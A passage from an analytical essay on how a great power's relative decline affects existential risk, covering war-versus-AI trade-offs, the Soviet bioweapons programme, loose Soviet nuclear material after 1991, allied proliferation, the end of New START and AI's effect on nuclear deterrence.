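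Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He guessed that about a tenth of that risk would disappear if people knew the great powers would not go to war. On these estimates, the possibility of great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk. He put the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 points, so most of the added risk must come from elsewhere, such as governments at war taking more chances with AI or engineered diseases.

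Beliefs about decline could also be a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that Western alarm about power moving to Asia might contribute to an AI arms race even if the shift itself did no harm.

### Weighing war against AI

As a hypothetical example, suppose a country's decline lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the risk of great-power war by three points. The decline makes the world safer only if fewer than a third of such wars would be as bad as the AI catastrophe.

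| Share of wars as bad as the AI catastrophe | Risk added by war | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 points | down 0.85 points |
| 20% | 0.6 points | down 0.4 points |
| 33% | 1 point | none |
| 50% | 1.5 points | up 0.5 points |

Ord's estimates support the figures near the top of the table. If the chance of a great-power war this century were one in three, his 1.7 percentage points would mean that about 5% of such wars end in existential catastrophe. But a nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who eventually rebuilt, so someone who wants to prevent mass death should use a higher percentage than someone concerned only with extinction.

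The assumed one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk may also be too large, because halving training budgets once would delay frontier AI by only about five months. With a reduction of 0.2 points, the decline would do more harm than good if more than one in fifteen wars were as bad as the AI catastrophe.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union kept funding extremely dangerous research while its economy stagnated. In 1972, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Soviet leaders soon created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on these weapons. At its height, the entire Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

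Scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. In April 1979, a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The programme kept growing in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme's Biopreparat agency who later moved to the United States, said that a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

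The Soviet biological weapons programme continued while Gorbachev was negotiating missile cuts. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

Stagnation neither caused nor ended the Soviet germ weapons programme. The programme began much earlier, and Soviet officials suspected that the United States had secretly kept one of its own. Germ weapons are also cheap compared with armies, and few Soviet reformers knew enough about the programme to object. So if a declining China cut its missiles or its army, that would be weak evidence that it had also given up dangerous work that satellites cannot detect.

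### Unguarded weapons after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 strategic warheads. Laboratories often could not pay their staff, and in 1996 the director of one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories killed himself after months without enough money for wages. Some people tried to sell nuclear material they had access to. In 1992, an engineer at a plant near Moscow gradually stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and in 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms in Prague.

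The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Their programme paid for locks, fences, secure railway wagons and the destruction of missiles and silos. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. In 1994, Americans flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for more than twenty bombs, from Kazakhstan to Tennessee. The programme also dismantled the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk. A separate centre in Moscow used American, European and Japanese money to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research.

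No terrorist group or foreign government is known to have built a nuclear bomb from stolen Soviet material. Nobody can say how much the Nunn-Lugar program contributed to this, but some material was stolen, so the danger was real.

The remedy depended on a rich outside power that was willing to help, and on a Russian government that let Americans in. Congress nearly refused to help, and an earlier proposal for $1 billion failed in November 1991 because many members did not want to send aid to a former enemy. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, the year it seized Crimea from Ukraine. Ukraine had given up its warheads partly in return for a Russian promise to respect its borders, so another country in its position might now refuse to give up its own.

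If China collapsed, the United States could afford a similar programme, though Chinese generals might not accept it. If the United States collapsed, China might have the money, but it is hard to imagine an American government letting Chinese technicians into its nuclear storage sites. If both countries were in deep trouble, there might be nobody to fund one. An ordinary recession would not create this problem. Russian output fell by roughly 40% in the 1990s, and nobody forecasts a similar fall for either country.

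### Allies that doubt American protection

A much smaller loss of standing can still lead more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Many American allies have not built their own because the United States promises to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise is hard to believe even when the United States is strong, since keeping it could lead to the destruction of American cities.

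American troops abroad make the American nuclear guarantee more believable, because a president would find it harder to ignore an attack that killed American soldiers. Digi24's *NATO 3.0, un pariu periculos*, a Romanian summary of an analysis in Foreign Policy, describes a plan by the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby to leave Europe's conventional defence mostly to Europeans while keeping the nuclear guarantee. The Pentagon announced in May that it would withdraw about 5,000 soldiers from Germany, and another 25,000 to 40,000 may leave Europe. According to the analysis, a hurried withdrawal would weaken the guarantee and encourage allies to build their own nuclear weapons.

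Ten European countries have turned to France for additional protection, according to Hindustan Times' *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*. President Emmanuel Macron plans to deploy aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons around Europe, but only France would decide whether to use them. This may make Poland and Germany less tempted to build their own nuclear weapons. France is also adding to its arsenal of about 290 warheads and will stop publishing the total. The arrangement could weaken after the French presidential election next spring, because Marine Le Pen's party leads the polls and some analysts doubt that allies would trust her to deter Russia.

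Politicians in Poland, Sweden and Germany have already discussed national nuclear weapons. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, warns that building them would take years and might set off another arms race, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno. He wants a new bargain with the United States that gives Europeans a larger role in nuclear deterrence.

Public support for acquiring nuclear weapons is strongest in South Korea, but falling trust in American protection does not explain it well. Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) found a record 80% in favour, up from 76.2% a year earlier, while confidence in American nuclear protection rose ten points to 59%. A Gallup Korea poll in August found lower support, with 65% in favour and 30% against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026).

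South Korean officials and experts are more cautious than the public about acquiring nuclear weapons. *Breaking Bad*, a survey of the country's strategic elites, finds that only a minority support a South Korean bomb and concludes that fears of a nuclear South Korea are exaggerated. But 51% of the opponents would change their minds if the United States abandoned the country, for example by withdrawing its ground troops. That shift would probably produce a majority in favour. American actions may therefore matter more than American popularity.

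Each new nuclear state adds possible confrontations between nuclear powers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which makes 36 pairs. If South Korea, Japan and Poland joined them, there would be 66. Most of the new pairs would be friendly, but not Japan and China, or Poland and Russia. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make their owners more careful, so a slow spread might prevent wars. His argument is weakest for the years when a country is building its first bombs, because that is when its enemy has the most to gain by attacking.

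These risks come mainly from changes in policy, since the United States still has thousands of warheads and can afford to keep troops in Germany. Relative decline may still have contributed to the withdrawals. Colby wants to concentrate on Asia, which is what MacDonald and Parent would expect of a power that no longer has the resources to be strong everywhere.

### Nuclear limits after New START

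The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming.

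Russia offered to keep observing New START's main limits informally. The United States had not answered when the treaty expired, Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China but has not begun negotiating with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists notes that no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, and expects the United States and Russia to plan for the worst if they cannot agree on a replacement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that both seem ready to deploy more weapons.

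The United States could have accepted the Russian offer and given up almost nothing, so American weakness did not force this outcome. But China's rise made a two-country treaty less attractive to Washington. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers of warheads, but this is harder for three rivals if each wants to match the other two combined. If each country had 1,550 warheads, each would face 3,100. Whatever the numbers, at most one of the three can match the other two combined, unless one of them has no weapons.

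The problem at present is the size of the gap between the arsenals. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits near the American level would let China greatly expand its arsenal, while limits near the Chinese level would require the United States and Russia to scrap most of their weapons.

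Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". He notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

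### Disease surveillance

The difference between lost capacity and changed policy is clearer in health programmes. After the Soviet collapse, governments that had once controlled diphtheria struggled to supply vaccines. Vaccination faltered and the disease returned, with more than 150,000 cases and about 5,000 deaths across the former Soviet states during the 1990s.

The United States chose to make its recent cuts. Trump ordered the country to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. His administration also closed USAID, the foreign aid agency, which had helped poorer countries detect outbreaks. The WHO, whose largest donor had been the United States, cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

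Some of the programmes at risk were very cheap. The United States alone had funded a network of more than 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella, for about $8 million a year. Five American technology companies planned to spend about 100,000 times as much on infrastructure in 2026. A future president could restore funding for such programmes even in a recession, although trained staff may have left by then.

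Disease surveillance also matters for AI risk, because AI might help someone design a dangerous virus. Slower AI progress would leave more time to prepare, but a government that has stopped looking for outbreaks would waste some of that time.

### An AI race and nuclear deterrence

AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous, especially if the balance of power seems to be shifting. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race exposes each country to three dangers: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI.

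Automation is one way a war could start. As weapons act faster, leaders have less time to decide in a crisis, and some may let AI decide whether to launch. Rendall and colleagues think this option might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to help launch missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, that system left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

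Human judgment mattered in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm. An AI system might have decided the same, or been calmer than a frightened person. But Rendall and colleagues warn that such a system could miss things people grasp intuitively, that an enemy might trick it, and that officials might trust it too much. A declining country whose AI had fallen behind could feel less secure and so rely on a worse system.

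Before the Shenzhen summit, American, Chinese and Russian negotiators discussed restricting AI in nuclear command, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). The Korea Times mentions no such restriction in its account of the declaration.

An AI race could also make it harder to judge which country is stronger. Governments can count missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise, so two countries might each expect to win the same war. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled some of its defences.

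Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might also find hidden weapons or stop incoming missiles. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a surprise attack would normally destroy 80% of a country's warheads, and that AI raises this to 98%. China, with 600 warheads, would have 12 left instead of 120. If defences then stopped nine out of ten, about one would get through, compared with ten for a country that started with 5,000. China would therefore have reason to fear American progress in AI before the United States had reason to fear Chinese progress, and an obvious response would be to build more warheads.

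Fearon doubts that AI could enable a first strike that destroys a country's nuclear weapons, because the defending country can use countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of such a strike could be dangerous even if mistaken, because a government that expects to lose its weapons may launch them too quickly in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an AI race would lead to a preventive war, partly because the rival has nuclear weapons and partly because many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the researchers think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as American leaders did during the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Such a crisis might begin over Taiwan and its chip factories.

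Advanced AI could also reduce the danger of war by helping countries monitor arms agreements, make binding promises and avoid misjudging each other. Rapid growth might also leave them less to fight over. Most of these benefits would come after a country had built such a system, but fear of a rival's breakthrough could cause a crisis before then.
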